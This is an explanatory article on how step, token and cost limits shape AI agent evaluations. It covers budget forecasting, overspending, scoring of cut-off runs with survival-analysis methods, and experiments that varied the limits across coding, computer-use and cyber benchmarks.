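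The study covered five models on box-pushing puzzles, research questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. The model that solved the most tasks was often not the best forecaster. On SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 71.9% of tasks, but its predicted ranges contained the true remaining cost only 30.3% of the time on successful runs. GPT-5.2 Instant solved 57.8%, and its ranges contained the true cost 44.3% of the time. In every environment, all five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it.

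The models were also slow to recognize failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when little budget was left to try a different approach.

The forecasts could still save money. Lin and colleagues calculated that, depending on the model, having the harness end each run at the model's first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. On the box-pushing puzzles, training a small model on examples of good forecasts raised its accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further training, its cost ranges covered the true value only 47% of the time.

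The forecasts came from replays, so they could not influence the original runs. The experiment shows that current agents forecast badly, but not how much this hurts their performance.

### Agents that overspend

Stating a budget doesn't ensure that an agent keeps to it. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models a notional $10,000 to spend on web searches across a series of questions. One experiment used 500 questions and varied the price of a search. At $50, for example, the budget covered 200 searches. Before each question, the prompt listed the price, the total budget, and the number of questions answered and searches made so far. One version also included the number of searches remaining, while another left the model to work it out.

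Wu and colleagues let models go over budget so they could count the excess. Most of the six open models, which ranged from 3 to 120 billion parameters, searched less as the price rose but still exceeded the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B came closest to staying within it. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 3.1 24B responded only weakly to the price. When the prompt omitted the number of searches remaining, all six failed to control their spending. If a harness gives the agent only a total and leaves it to work out what remains, the evaluation therefore tests arithmetic and record-keeping as well as the task.

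The models also used the budget on the wrong questions. When Wu and colleagues scored the results, they counted searches in the order the model had made them and gave no credit for any beyond the budget. A model that searched for things it already knew therefore had less of the budget left for later questions. Unnecessary searches could also harm the answers. GPT-OSS-120B answered 150 of the 500 questions well without searching, and forcing it to search made 48 of those answers worse.

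Stronger models can overspend even with regular feedback. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, gave each tool a price and told the agent its budget status after every call. Strong models often went over budget because they repeated failed calls or followed unproductive leads. More advanced reasoning models complied better, but they became so cautious that they solved far fewer tasks than the budget allowed. The scoring rule was strict:

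reward = answer quality × (1 if total cost ≤ budget, otherwise 0)

A correct answer scores zero if it goes even one cent over budget, which makes sense when the budget represents a real spending limit. To help agents stay within it, the researchers added a planner. Before each purchase, the planner estimates the cost of the remaining steps and blocks the call if it seems unaffordable. It divides a tool's price by its chance of success, so a $2 call that works half the time counts as $4.

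### One budget for several problems

Most benchmarks give each task its own budget, so an agent loses nothing by using all of it. R³-Bench groups six problems into a contest with one shared budget. It has 50 contests each in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. Each contest contains three easy problems, two medium ones and one hard one, in random order and without difficulty labels.

In the version with tools, the budget counts commands that do computation, such as running a program or a test. It doesn't count writing files, recording answers, or the two commands the agent uses to mark which problem it is working on. Those marks let the researchers see where the agent used its budget. The agent always sees how much of the budget remains. Wang and colleagues set the budget at 20% or 80% of what the same model used without a limit, so that the limit would be similarly tight for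 models that normally use different amounts.

They also ran each model on each problem alone, five times at each of five budget levels. From these results they calculated the best possible division of the contest budget in hindsight. The table gives the average number of programming problems solved out of six, followed by the number expected under the best division.

| Model | 20% budget: actual | 20% budget: best division | 80% budget: actual | 80% budget: best division |
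|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.60 | 4.90 | 4.10 | 5.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.56 | 4.52 | 5.08 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.02 | 3.90 | 4.06 | 5.06 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.78 | 2.96 | 4.72 | 5.46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 4.80 | 5.53 |
| Hy-3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.38 | 3.56 |

Under the tighter budget, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved about half as many problems as it could have with the best division of that budget, while GPT-5.5 came close to its best. On abstract reasoning with the same 20% budget, however, GPT-5.5 solved 1.80 problems when it could have solved 4.92. The calculation probably exaggerates these gaps somewhat, because it picks the most favourable levels from only five runs each, and some of those will have been lucky.

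Under the tighter budget, four of the six models most often missed achievable problems because they had spent the budget on others. Under the looser budget, four models most often missed them because they gave up after partial progress, even though they had solved the same problems when each was given alone.

Wang and colleagues then required three of the models to try every problem once before returning to any of them. This raised all three models' programming scores, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rising from 2.60 to 4.10, but lowered GLM-5.2's mathematics score from 4.48 to 4.04. Tests give quick evidence of whether a program is on the right track, while a brief attempt at a mathematics problem often gives less. The best way to spend a shared budget depends on the subject, so a contest score partly reflects whether the agent divides its budget in a way that suits the subject.

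### Fixed limits and extensions

Gao and Peng compared fixed turn limits with limits that the harness extended when an agent ran out of turns. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and three models from 2025. They first ran each model without a limit, then set limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the number of turns it took. For Claude 4 Sonnet, these limits were about 44, 52 and 64 turns. All the limited agents saw a running count of the turns they had left.

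In the extended condition, an agent began with the lower limit. If it used up its turns without finishing, it received a message granting enough extra turns to reach the next percentile. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, started with 44 turns and could receive eight more. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the total cost of all 100 tasks.

| Limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
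|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75%, $585 | 63%, $408 | 62%, $322 |
| Fixed at 25th percentile | 60%, $313 | 26%, $51 | 49%, $120 |
| Fixed at 50th percentile | 63%, $384 | 52%, $82 | 57%, $163 |
| 25th, extended to 50th | 64%, $324 | 55%, $78 | 57%, $123 |
| Fixed at 75th percentile | 71%, $447 | 65%, $129 | 57%, $198 |
| 50th, extended to 75th | 70%, $387 | 64%, $98 | 59%, $174 |

A fixed limit at the 75th percentile cut costs by 24% to 68% and changed the number of solved tasks by between −5 and +2. Costs fell most for Gemini 2.5 Pro because a few very long runs had been expensive. Its turns fell by 28%, but its input tokens fell by 65%, since the later turns of a long run include the most history as input.

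Extensions saved a further 6% to 24% compared with a fixed limit of the same maximum length. Success rates differed by at most three tasks out of 100, which is too little to distinguish from chance with only one run per condition. Agents may finish sooner when the balance they are shown is smaller, which would fit the fall in total turns in all six comparisons. This explanation is likelier than Gao and Peng's, which is that extensions avoid giving easy tasks more turns than they need, because an agent that finishes early under a fixed limit isn't charged for its unused turns. The dollar savings might be different in practice, because the experiment did not use providers' discounts for rereading stored text.

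One task shows how a lower starting limit might help. With a fixed limit of 64 turns, Claude 4 Sonnet spent more than 30 on a test script covering 15 classes at once and ran out before it produced a fix. When it started with 52 turns, it changed the classes one by one and used the 12-turn extension to check its work. In ten repeat runs under each rule, the agent succeeded four times with the extension and twice without it. This result fits the researchers' explanation, but ten runs per rule are too few to establish a difference.

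They also estimated the success rate without reminders by counting every success in the unlimited runs that came after the limit as a failure. With the limit at the 25th percentile, Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate was 60% with reminders and 24% by this estimate. At the 75th percentile, the figures were 71% and 63%. Part of the gap comes from the method, because a limit at a model's own 25th percentile cuts off about three-quarters of its recorded runs, so the estimate could not have been much above 25%. The estimate also counts a run as a failure if the agent had already made a correct fix but was still checking it. New runs with a hidden limit, graded on the state of the code when the limit was reached, would probably have scored higher.

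Even so, the comparison shows a problem with cutting long runs short after the fact. An agent with no limit has no reason to hurry, so its progress after 44 turns is weak evidence of what it could do if it knew from the start that it had only 44.

### Matching the rule to the purpose

A visible budget tests how well an agent plans with limited resources, as well as how well it does the task. The agent has to estimate how much of the budget its work will use, choose what to leave out and stop in time. BAGEN and R³-Bench both found that models differ widely in these skills. An evaluator may want to measure them, but they are a distraction when the question is whether an agent can repair software at all.

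Hiding the limit keeps agents from planning around it but penalizes those that explore first. Suppose one agent spends 30 turns reading a codebase and makes a correct edit on turn 31, while another makes a rough fix on turn 5 and improves it gradually. With a hidden limit of 25 turns, the first agent gets no credit and the second may get full credit. The first agent's low score would reflect a working style that suited its instructions, and it might have read less and edited sooner if it had known the limit.

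Raising the limit until few runs reach it reduces both problems but costs more. When the limit has to stay low, evaluators should choose the rules based on what the score is for and publish them with the score.

| Purpose | What the agent should see | What should happen at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring whether an agent can do a task | No balance, with a limit that few runs reach | A final turn to submit, then grading |
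| Predicting results in a product with a cap | The same information the product would give | Whatever the product does with unfinished work |
| Testing how well an agent manages a budget | A running balance from the start | No more paid work, but free submission |
| Observing an agent's usual pace | No announcement and no balance | Grading of the state reached |
| Enforcing a real spending limit | Prices and a running balance | Blocked purchases, or a zero for overspending |

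## Scoring runs that were cut off

A wrong answer and a cut-off run often both score zero. An agent that submits a wrong answer has failed the task in that run, however much budget remained, but a run that the harness stops after 20 steps shows only that the agent had not succeeded by then.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) illustrates this with three attempts by a small model, Qwen3-8B, to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One attempt gave the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another contained an arithmetic error, rejected 97 and ended with 353 after 3,032 tokens. The last was still testing 43 when it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, so the answer it would have given is unknown.

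Weak agents seem to be cut off more often than strong ones. *CURA* (2026), a study of warning systems for agents that operate computers, counts 71 failures by a strong agent. The agent claimed to have finished in 64 of them and ran out of steps in only six. A weaker agent, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, reached the 100-step limit in 147 runs, and the grader still passed 15 of those. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports a similar pattern on Terminal-Bench, where the weakest agents mostly ran out of time rather than giving wrong answers. Of the timed-out runs that went to the grader, 11.8% passed.

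### The success curve

A success curve gives the average score at every budget up to the limit. McFadyen and colleagues define it for N runs as

S(t) = (1/N) Σ s_i · 1(κ_i ≤ t)

where s_i is the credit that run i earns and κ_i is the budget it had used when it earned that credit. The term 1(κ_i ≤ t) equals 1 if the run earned its credit within budget t, and 0 otherwise. On most benchmarks s_i is either 1 or 0, but it can be a fraction if the grader gives partial credit.

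Suppose an agent makes five runs. Four succeed, at tool calls 4, 9, 18 and 40. The fifth fails when the agent submits a wrong answer at call 30.

| Limit | Succeeded | Wrong | Cut off | Success among all runs, S(t) | Success among finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 calls | 2 | 0 | 3 | 40% | 100% |
| 20 calls | 3 | 0 | 2 | 60% | 100% |
| 50 calls | 4 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 80% |

As the limit rises from 10 to 50 calls, the success rate among all runs doubles, while the rate among finished runs falls. The agent hasn't become less accurate. The higher limit simply gives it time to finish the run that ends in a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues make this point about accuracy among completed responses in general: it describes a group whose membership changes with the budget. The two rates are linked by

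success among all runs = share of runs that finished × success among finished runs

With a limit of 20 calls, for example, 60% of the runs finish and all of those succeed.

### Choosing the denominator

The choice between these rates made a large difference in an audit by Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*. They gave agents 500 arithmetic word problems, twice each, along with a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results. Each run could take up to 50 steps. The 1,000 runs by one model, nemotron-3-ultra, ended as follows:

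- 831 gave the right answer.
- 41 gave a wrong answer.
- 79 reached the step limit.
- 49 stopped without an answer.

nemotron-3-ultra was right in 83.1% of all runs and in 95.3% of the 872 runs that produced an answer. The first figure is more useful to someone who needs a correct answer within 50 steps, and the second to someone who already has an answer from the model and wants to know how far to trust it. Claude Opus 4.8 never reached the step limit and was right in 93.7% of its runs. nemotron-3-ultra therefore looks 10.6 points worse than Opus 4.8 if all its runs are counted, but 1.6 points better if only those that produced an answer are counted.

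The 95.3% figure may overstate the share of problems that nemotron-3-ultra could solve with unlimited steps. Hard problems usually take longer, so a limit removes more of them from the denominator. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, and an agent with no limit would solve 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, or 70 tasks in all. If a limit cuts off 40 of the hard runs at random, the agent gets 45 of the 50 easy tasks right and 5 of the 10 remaining hard ones. Its success rate among answered tasks is then 50 out of 60, or 83%, which is 13 points higher than its rate with no limit. Something similar may have happened in the audit, since Adeniji and colleagues describe nemotron-3-ultra as the model that most often got caught in loops.

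Evaluators can avoid guessing by calculating bounds on the success rate. If all 128 runs without an answer would have failed, the rate is 83.1%. If all of them would have succeeded, it is (831 + 128) / 1,000, or 95.9%. The 95.3% figure is near the top of this range because it amounts to assuming that 122 of the 128 would have succeeded.

| Assumption about the runs without an answer | Success rate |
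|---|---|
| All would have failed | 83.1% |
| Only the 79 at the step limit would have succeeded | 91.0% |
| They would have succeeded as often as the others | 95.3% |
| All would have succeeded | 95.9% |

The upper bound depends on how the evaluator treats the 49 runs that stopped without reaching the step limit. If the agent gave up, more steps would not have helped, and the highest possible rate is 91.0%. But the harness also limited each response to 1,024 tokens. A response that hits that limit may contain neither a tool call nor an answer, so some of the 49 may have been cut off as well. The evaluator can check this if the trace records why each response ended.

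The audit also gives a 95% confidence interval of 80.7% to 85.3% for the model's accuracy. This interval covers chance variation in how often the model succeeds under the 50-step limit, but not the uncertainty about what the unfinished runs would have achieved, which is much larger here.

### Cut-off runs as censored data

Statisticians call a cut-off run *right-censored*, a term from survival analysis. In a ten-year study of hip implants, some implants still work when the study ends. The researchers know that those implants lasted at least ten years, but not when they will fail. For an agent, the event being timed is success rather than failure, and time is measured in steps or tokens.

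The standard methods assume that censoring is *non-informative*. In a medical study, this means that the event is just as likely for censored patients as for those whom the researchers continue to follow (*Modelling competing risks in nephrology research*). A step limit set in advance usually satisfies this assumption, according to *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), because the harness applies the limit regardless of how the agent is doing, although the cut-off runs will still be slower than average. WebArena's rule of stopping agents that repeat themselves selects runs that look unlikely to succeed, so those runs need separate treatment. *Proper Scoring Rules* also excludes runs that ended because the agent wrote a tool call the software could not read, since the agent caused that ending.

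Censoring methods are most useful when runs had different limits. The Kaplan–Meier method can, for example, combine runs limited to 20 steps with runs limited to 50. At each step where a run succeeds, it counts the runs still going, n, and the runs that succeed, d. It then estimates the chance that a run has not succeeded by step t as the product of (1 − d/n) over all such steps up to t. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this method to study when agents make a claim that ends the episode, treating agents that never do so as censored at step 20.

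The method goes wrong if an evaluator treats a voluntary wrong answer as censored. In the five invented runs, the successes at calls 4, 9 and 18 leave two runs going. If the evaluator counts the wrong answer at call 30 as a cut-off, only one run remains at call 40, and it succeeds. The estimated chance of not having succeeded is then

4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 0/1 = 0

The method therefore estimates that 100% of runs succeed within 40 calls, although one of the five has already submitted a wrong answer. The error comes from assuming that this run could still have succeeded.

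Medical researchers have the same problem when a patient dies, because that patient can no longer need a replacement for a worn-out hip implant. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* explains that treating such patients as censored overestimates the risk of needing a replacement. It recommends treating death as a *competing event*, one that rules out the event of interest, and calculating the *cumulative incidence*, the probability that the event of interest has happened by a given time. For agents, the competing event is submitting a wrong answer. When every run has the same limit, the cumulative incidence of success is S(t), so the evaluator only has to keep wrong answers in the denominator.

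Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, follow the same principle when they measure how many of an agent's tool calls can be executed before the first invalid one. If a run ends by itself after six calls, they count the seventh as not reached rather than unknown.

### Scores at smaller limits from one set of long runs

An evaluator who has traces of long runs can calculate what the score would have been at any smaller limit. Wei, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *OfficeTown* for 406 office tasks, such as reconciling accounts or designing a mechanical fixture. They allowed each run up to 48 turns, then used these runs to calculate scores at 8, 16, 24, 32 and 48 turns. Separate runs for each limit could have taken up to 128 turns per task.

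Under their rule for a limit of T turns, a run keeps its final score if it had ended by turn T and scores zero otherwise. A run's final score is the share of the task's weighted requirements that the agent met, and a model's score is always the average over all 406 tasks. The table shows the turn by which each model's score reached 40, and its score at 48 turns.

| Model | Turns to reach a score of 40 | Score at 48 turns |
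|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16 | 88.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 42 | 40.4 |

With a limit of 16 turns, Opus 5.5 would have scored below 40 by this rule, compared with 67.5 at 48 turns. A limit can also change which model scores higher. When Wei, Ying and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on their data, its final score on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, rose, but it needed more turns to reach a score of 50. With a low enough limit, it would therefore have scored below the original model, and the training would have looked harmful.

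Calculating scores in this way assumes that the agent would have behaved the same under a shorter limit. The assumption is safe if the agent doesn't know its limit and the harness does nothing differently before the end, because the first 16 turns of a 48-turn run are then just like a run with a hidden limit of 16. It often fails if the agent knows its limit. *AdaTurn* (2026) describes an image-analysis agent trained to take its turn budget into account. The agent uses extra turns for checking when the budget is large and answers from partial evidence when the budget is small. Scores calculated from its long runs would probably understate what it could do with few turns, as happened when Gao and Peng truncated long coding runs that had already finished.

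Training under a limit can also change how long a model takes. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), a limit of about 4,000 tokens cut off every response by the original Qwen3.5-4B to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. After the model was trained under that limit, only 22% of its responses were cut off. A success curve for one version of a model may therefore not predict the next version's results well.

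The evaluator also has to know when each run succeeded. *OfficeTown* uses the turn on which the run ended, which is easy to find but often comes after the agent has succeeded. In the earlier coding agent example, the function was correct from turn 3, but the agent was still writing tests on turn 6.

To determine more exactly when a run succeeded, the evaluator has to judge intermediate states, which requires either saved copies of the environment or a replay of the recorded tool calls in a fresh copy. Rezaeian and colleagues used replay on one benchmark to find the first call that could not be executed. Replay only works if the environment responds the same way each time, which a live website or a simulated customer may not do. When the correct outcome is an unchanged database, as with the forbidden refund, a state check would count the run as successful from turn 0, so evaluators should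 require a submission on such tasks.

### Crediting any correct submission or only the last

Some evaluations let agents submit more than once. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run and gave full credit if any was correct, treating the first correct submission as the point of success. They removed multiple-choice questions from one benchmark because an agent could have kept guessing until it got the right answer.

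Suppose the correct answer is 15 and an agent submits 12, then 15, then 12 again. The run succeeds if any correct submission counts, but fails if only the last one does. The first rule measures whether the agent can find the answer, and suits tasks where a test or proof checker can pick out the right attempt. The second also measures whether the agent can recognize the right answer and keep it, which matters more to a user who has no way to check.

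The rule also affects whether the success curve can fall as the budget grows. If the score at each budget depends on the latest submission, the curve can fall when agents replace good answers with bad ones, but it can't fall if any correct submission counts, because later mistakes don't remove credit.

McFadyen and colleagues tested how the rule affected runs in which agents received no feedback about whether their submissions were correct. Counting only the first or the last submission lowered success rates on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Success rates did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct repair kept it.

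### The slope at the cap

The end of a success curve shows whether agents were still gaining when the budget ran out. McFadyen and colleagues measure this with the slope at the cap, where the cap is the largest budget tested and y is the success rate in percentage points:

slope = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log10(2)

The numerator is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing it by log10(2), about 0.301, gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget. If an agent solves 58% of tasks within 5 million tokens and 61% within 10 million, the slope is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase. The agent would reach 71% with 100 million tokens only if the curve kept rising at the same rate.

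McFadyen and colleagues describe remaining growth as weak if the slope is below 1 point, which means that the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points. With five runs on each of 100 tasks, a single run can decide whether growth counts as weak, because one extra success in the second half of the budget gives a slope of 0.7 and two give 1.3. Chance may therefore explain why, on SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 was above the threshold only without feedback and Opus 4.6 only with it.

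A larger budget might still help even when the slope is flat. If the five invented runs had a limit of 36 calls, three would have succeeded by call 18 and no more by call 36. The slope would be zero, even though another run needed only four more calls to succeed.

A curve can also flatten because something other than the budget ended the runs. McFadyen and colleagues had a language model stop any run in which it judged at least three consecutive submissions to be equivalent. On SWE-Bench Pro without feedback, this rule ended 92% of runs, and 8% used up their tokens. On Terminal-Bench, 34% used up their tokens. When few runs are still going at the cap, a flat slope is weak evidence of what agents could do with a different stopping rule or scaffold. Evaluators should publish the share of runs still going at the cap alongside the slope.

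The level at which a curve flattens also matters. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, the curves for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview both flattened before the cap of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack and had little left to gain.

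## Experiments that changed the limit

Researchers measure how a step limit affects scores by running the same agent on the same tasks with different limits. In some experiments the score more than doubled, and in others it barely changed. The size of the change depends mostly on how long the tasks are relative to the limit and whether the agent can do anything useful with extra steps.

### Limits between 5 and 150 steps

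Each research task in *EpiBench* consists of several questions, which agents answer by finding papers and combining evidence from their figures and tables. By default, an agent gets 10 tool calls per question and, if it runs out, one last chance to answer from what it has found. *EpiBench* compared limits of 5, 10 and 15 calls. Raising the limit from 5 to 10 increased the share of tasks on which agents answered every question correctly and sharply reduced failures due to the limit. Raising it to 15 made little further difference to either. A limit of 5 therefore stopped many agents that were still collecting evidence, while most failures at 15 had other causes.

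One of those causes is a benchmark rule that usually makes agents answer the last question of a task from memory, without tools, so extra calls can't help them there. Success rose substantially when the designers allowed tools on that question. Under the default rules, the best agent, built on GPT-5.2, answered every question correctly on about 40% of tasks, compared with 85% for two experts with PhDs.

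Other studies of short tasks found a similar levelling off. In *ESI-Bench* (2026), agents explore a virtual environment to gather evidence. Gemini 3.1's accuracy rose quickly between 5 and 15 steps, was almost flat after 30 and dipped slightly after 40. *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026) tested an agent that puts several objects in their places. It succeeded 51.5% of the time with 30 steps, 60.0% with 50 and 59.4% with 100. The paper attributes the final 0.6-point drop to mistakes that compound over longer runs, but a drop that small could easily be chance.

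The step limit mattered even less in *DSAgentBench* (2026), where agents carry out data analysis on a computer. Raising the limit from 15 to 50 steps increased the success rate from 24.5% to 25.8%. The agents failed mainly because of problems such as poor planning and faulty analysis, which extra steps did little to fix.

An overall score can hide large differences between tasks. *SceneActBench* (2026), a benchmark of 3D scene tasks, scored saved checkpoints from the same runs at limits from 10 to 150 steps. Overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points, depending on the model and its settings. Scores on camera tasks rose by an average of 51.3 points, while the change on tasks with articulated objects ranged from −3.0 to +6.1. The agents' ranking also changed as the limit grew.

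### OSWorld-Verified from 15 to 100 steps

When the OSWorld team released its repaired benchmark, it reran many agents with different step limits. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) singled out o3, an OpenAI reasoning model whose score rose from 9.1% to 23.0%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* reproduces the official results, including some the team added later in 2025.

| Agent | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
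|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| o3 with Jedi-7B | 42.4% | 50.6% | 51.0% |
| Agent S2.5 with o3 | 39.0% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 4.4% | not listed | 5.0% |

With 100 steps, o3 solved two and a half times as many tasks as with 15. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which could do few of the tasks, gained almost nothing from the extra steps. When o3 was paired with Jedi-7B, a small model that helps it find things on the screen, it solved 42.4% of tasks in 15 steps, almost twice as many as it solved alone in 100. The extra steps probably helped o3 in part by letting it recover from misplaced clicks, and adding Jedi-7B removed much of that need.

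Claude 4 Sonnet's lower score at 100 steps is weak evidence that longer runs hurt performance. The 2.5-point drop is about nine tasks out of 369, and each of the model's scores comes from a single run.

Agents have since overtaken the human success rate, which XLANG Lab estimated at about 72%. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% and a system from Intelligence Indeed scored 90.2%, both with 100 steps. Better agents also need fewer steps. In November 2025, GBOX Agent reached 64.2% with 15 steps, more than the best agent in the launch results reached with 150. The top entries now all use 100 steps, so the leaderboard can't show how much lower the newest agents would score under a tighter limit. *OSWORLD 2.0* has much longer tasks and a default limit of 500 steps.

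### An apparent effect that disappeared

Adeniji and colleagues had agents solve arithmetic problems with an unreliable calculator. They tested limits of 25, 50 and 150 steps, each with caps of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens per response. They ran every combination on 30 problems with three random seeds. The seed determines which calculator results are wrong. The table shows how many problems nemotron-3-ultra solved and how many of its 90 runs ended at a limit or without an answer.

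| Steps | Tokens per response | Seed 50 | Seed 51 | Seed 52 | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,024 | 23 | 26 | 26 | 13 |
| 25 | 4,096 | 27 | 28 | 27 | 6 |
| 50 | 1,024 | 21 | 27 | 27 | 13 |
| 50 | 4,096 | 27 | 25 | 26 | 10 |
| 150 | 1,024 | 24 | 28 | 27 | 9 |
| 150 | 4,096 | 25 | 28 | 27 | 8 |

Averaged over three seeds, the agent solved between 25.0 and 27.3 problems with each of the six combinations of step and token limits. Only one combination differed from the standard settings of 50 steps and 1,024 tokens at the 5% significance level, and that difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Seed 50 alone would suggest that the limits mattered, because the agent solved 21 problems with the standard settings and more with every other combination. With the other two seeds, it solved 27 with the standard settings. The second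 model they tested, gpt-oss-120b, solved between 27 and 29 problems in every run.

Some of the variation comes from which calculator results were wrong, and some may come from the computers serving the model, which changed between the first run and the repeats. Models also vary under identical conditions. In the larger audit, the researchers accidentally ran 432 questions twice with the same setup, and gpt-oss-20b switched between right and wrong on 8% of them, even though they had set its sampling to be as predictable as possible.

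Unfinished runs made up 59 of nemotron-3-ultra's 71 failures, but a higher step limit did little to prevent them. When the limit was raised from 25 to 150 steps, the number of unfinished runs fell only from 13 to 9 with the lower token cap and rose from 6 to 8 with the higher one. An agent that is stuck in a loop keeps looping when it has more steps. These problems are also short, since the Claude models never needed more than six steps on them in the 30-problem tests, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that take hundreds of steps.

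### Removing a cap of 5 million tokens

In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents jobs with millions of similar items, such as extracting an attribute from product listings. Asking a large model about every item would cost far too much, so an agent had to build a cheaper solution, for example by training a small model. It had 10 hours and 5 million tokens, with output tokens counted double and stored input at a tenth. Ten models each attempted three jobs twice, for 60 runs in total.

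The harness stopped 21 runs at the token cap, and eight of those had not delivered the required file of answers. The researchers repeated all 21 runs with the same stated budget but let agents exceed it. These were some of the changes in the average scores, which run from 0 to 1:

| Model and job | With the cap | Without the cap | Score without the cap compared with asking the model about each item |
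|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, detecting AI-written text | 0.713 | 0.929 | Higher |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, detecting AI-written text | 0.500 | 0.800 | About 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extracting attributes | 0.184 | 0.386 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, judging search results | 0.198 | 0.272 | About 49% |

Under the step limit, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.500 at detecting AI-written text, which is what guessing would give. Without the limit, it detected such text reasonably well. The experiment probably overstates the benefit of removing the limit, though, because the researchers repeated only the runs that had reached it. Some of those runs had gone unusually badly, and a second attempt might have gone better even with the same limit.

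Removing the cap also left most of the weak results unchanged. Before the change, 48 of the 60 runs scored clearly below what the same model achieved when asked about individual items, and afterwards 47 did. In 39 of the original runs, the agent had ended the run itself, sometimes far too early. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened one input file, saw the first 49 lines and concluded that the job had 49 items. It submitted 49 answers with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

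### Cyber tasks with 50 million tokens

Larger budgets helped more on cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests by the institute and Irregular, an AI security company. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both shortened older history so that agents could keep going. They compared models released before November 2025 with models released that month.

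Older and newer models both gained from the larger budgets, and the newer ones kept improving for longer. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget had passed 10 million tokens. Recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field.

Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to AISI's success rates, so each equal gain took about twice as many additional tokens as the one before. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the gains were steady, that would be about 5 points per doubling, and the last 5 points would take about half of the 50 million tokens.

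Individual runs were still affordable. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, while Irregular's ranged from under $1 for easier tasks to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. Irregular also calculated the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. On difficult tasks, this figure first fell as the budget grew, because more runs succeeded, and then rose as the remaining runs used tokens on approaches that were not working.

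AISI says its samples were large enough to show that budgets matter but too small to estimate success rates precisely. It also couldn't fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. It notes that results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggest that some software tasks may not benefit in the same way.

### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues tested whether the pattern extended beyond cybersecurity. They ran three Claude models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks, with the same scaffold and prompts. Each model attempted each task ten times, for a total of almost 24,000 runs. They also reused AISI's results from two cyber benchmarks. The first set of results covered ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which agents exploit a weakness to find a hidden string, with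 up to 50 million tokens per run. The second covered five models on The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, the agent received only the message "Your answer has been saved" after each submission. In the other half, it received feedback on whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. In both conditions, the harness prompted the agent to refine an unsuccessful answer or try something different.

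The researchers then measured how much the average score rose between the upper end of typical published limits and their own cap. The figures after ± show the spread between models. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in the limit, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Tasks | From | To | Gain in points | No feedback | Feedback | Gain per tenfold increase |
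|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.4 | 11.9 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
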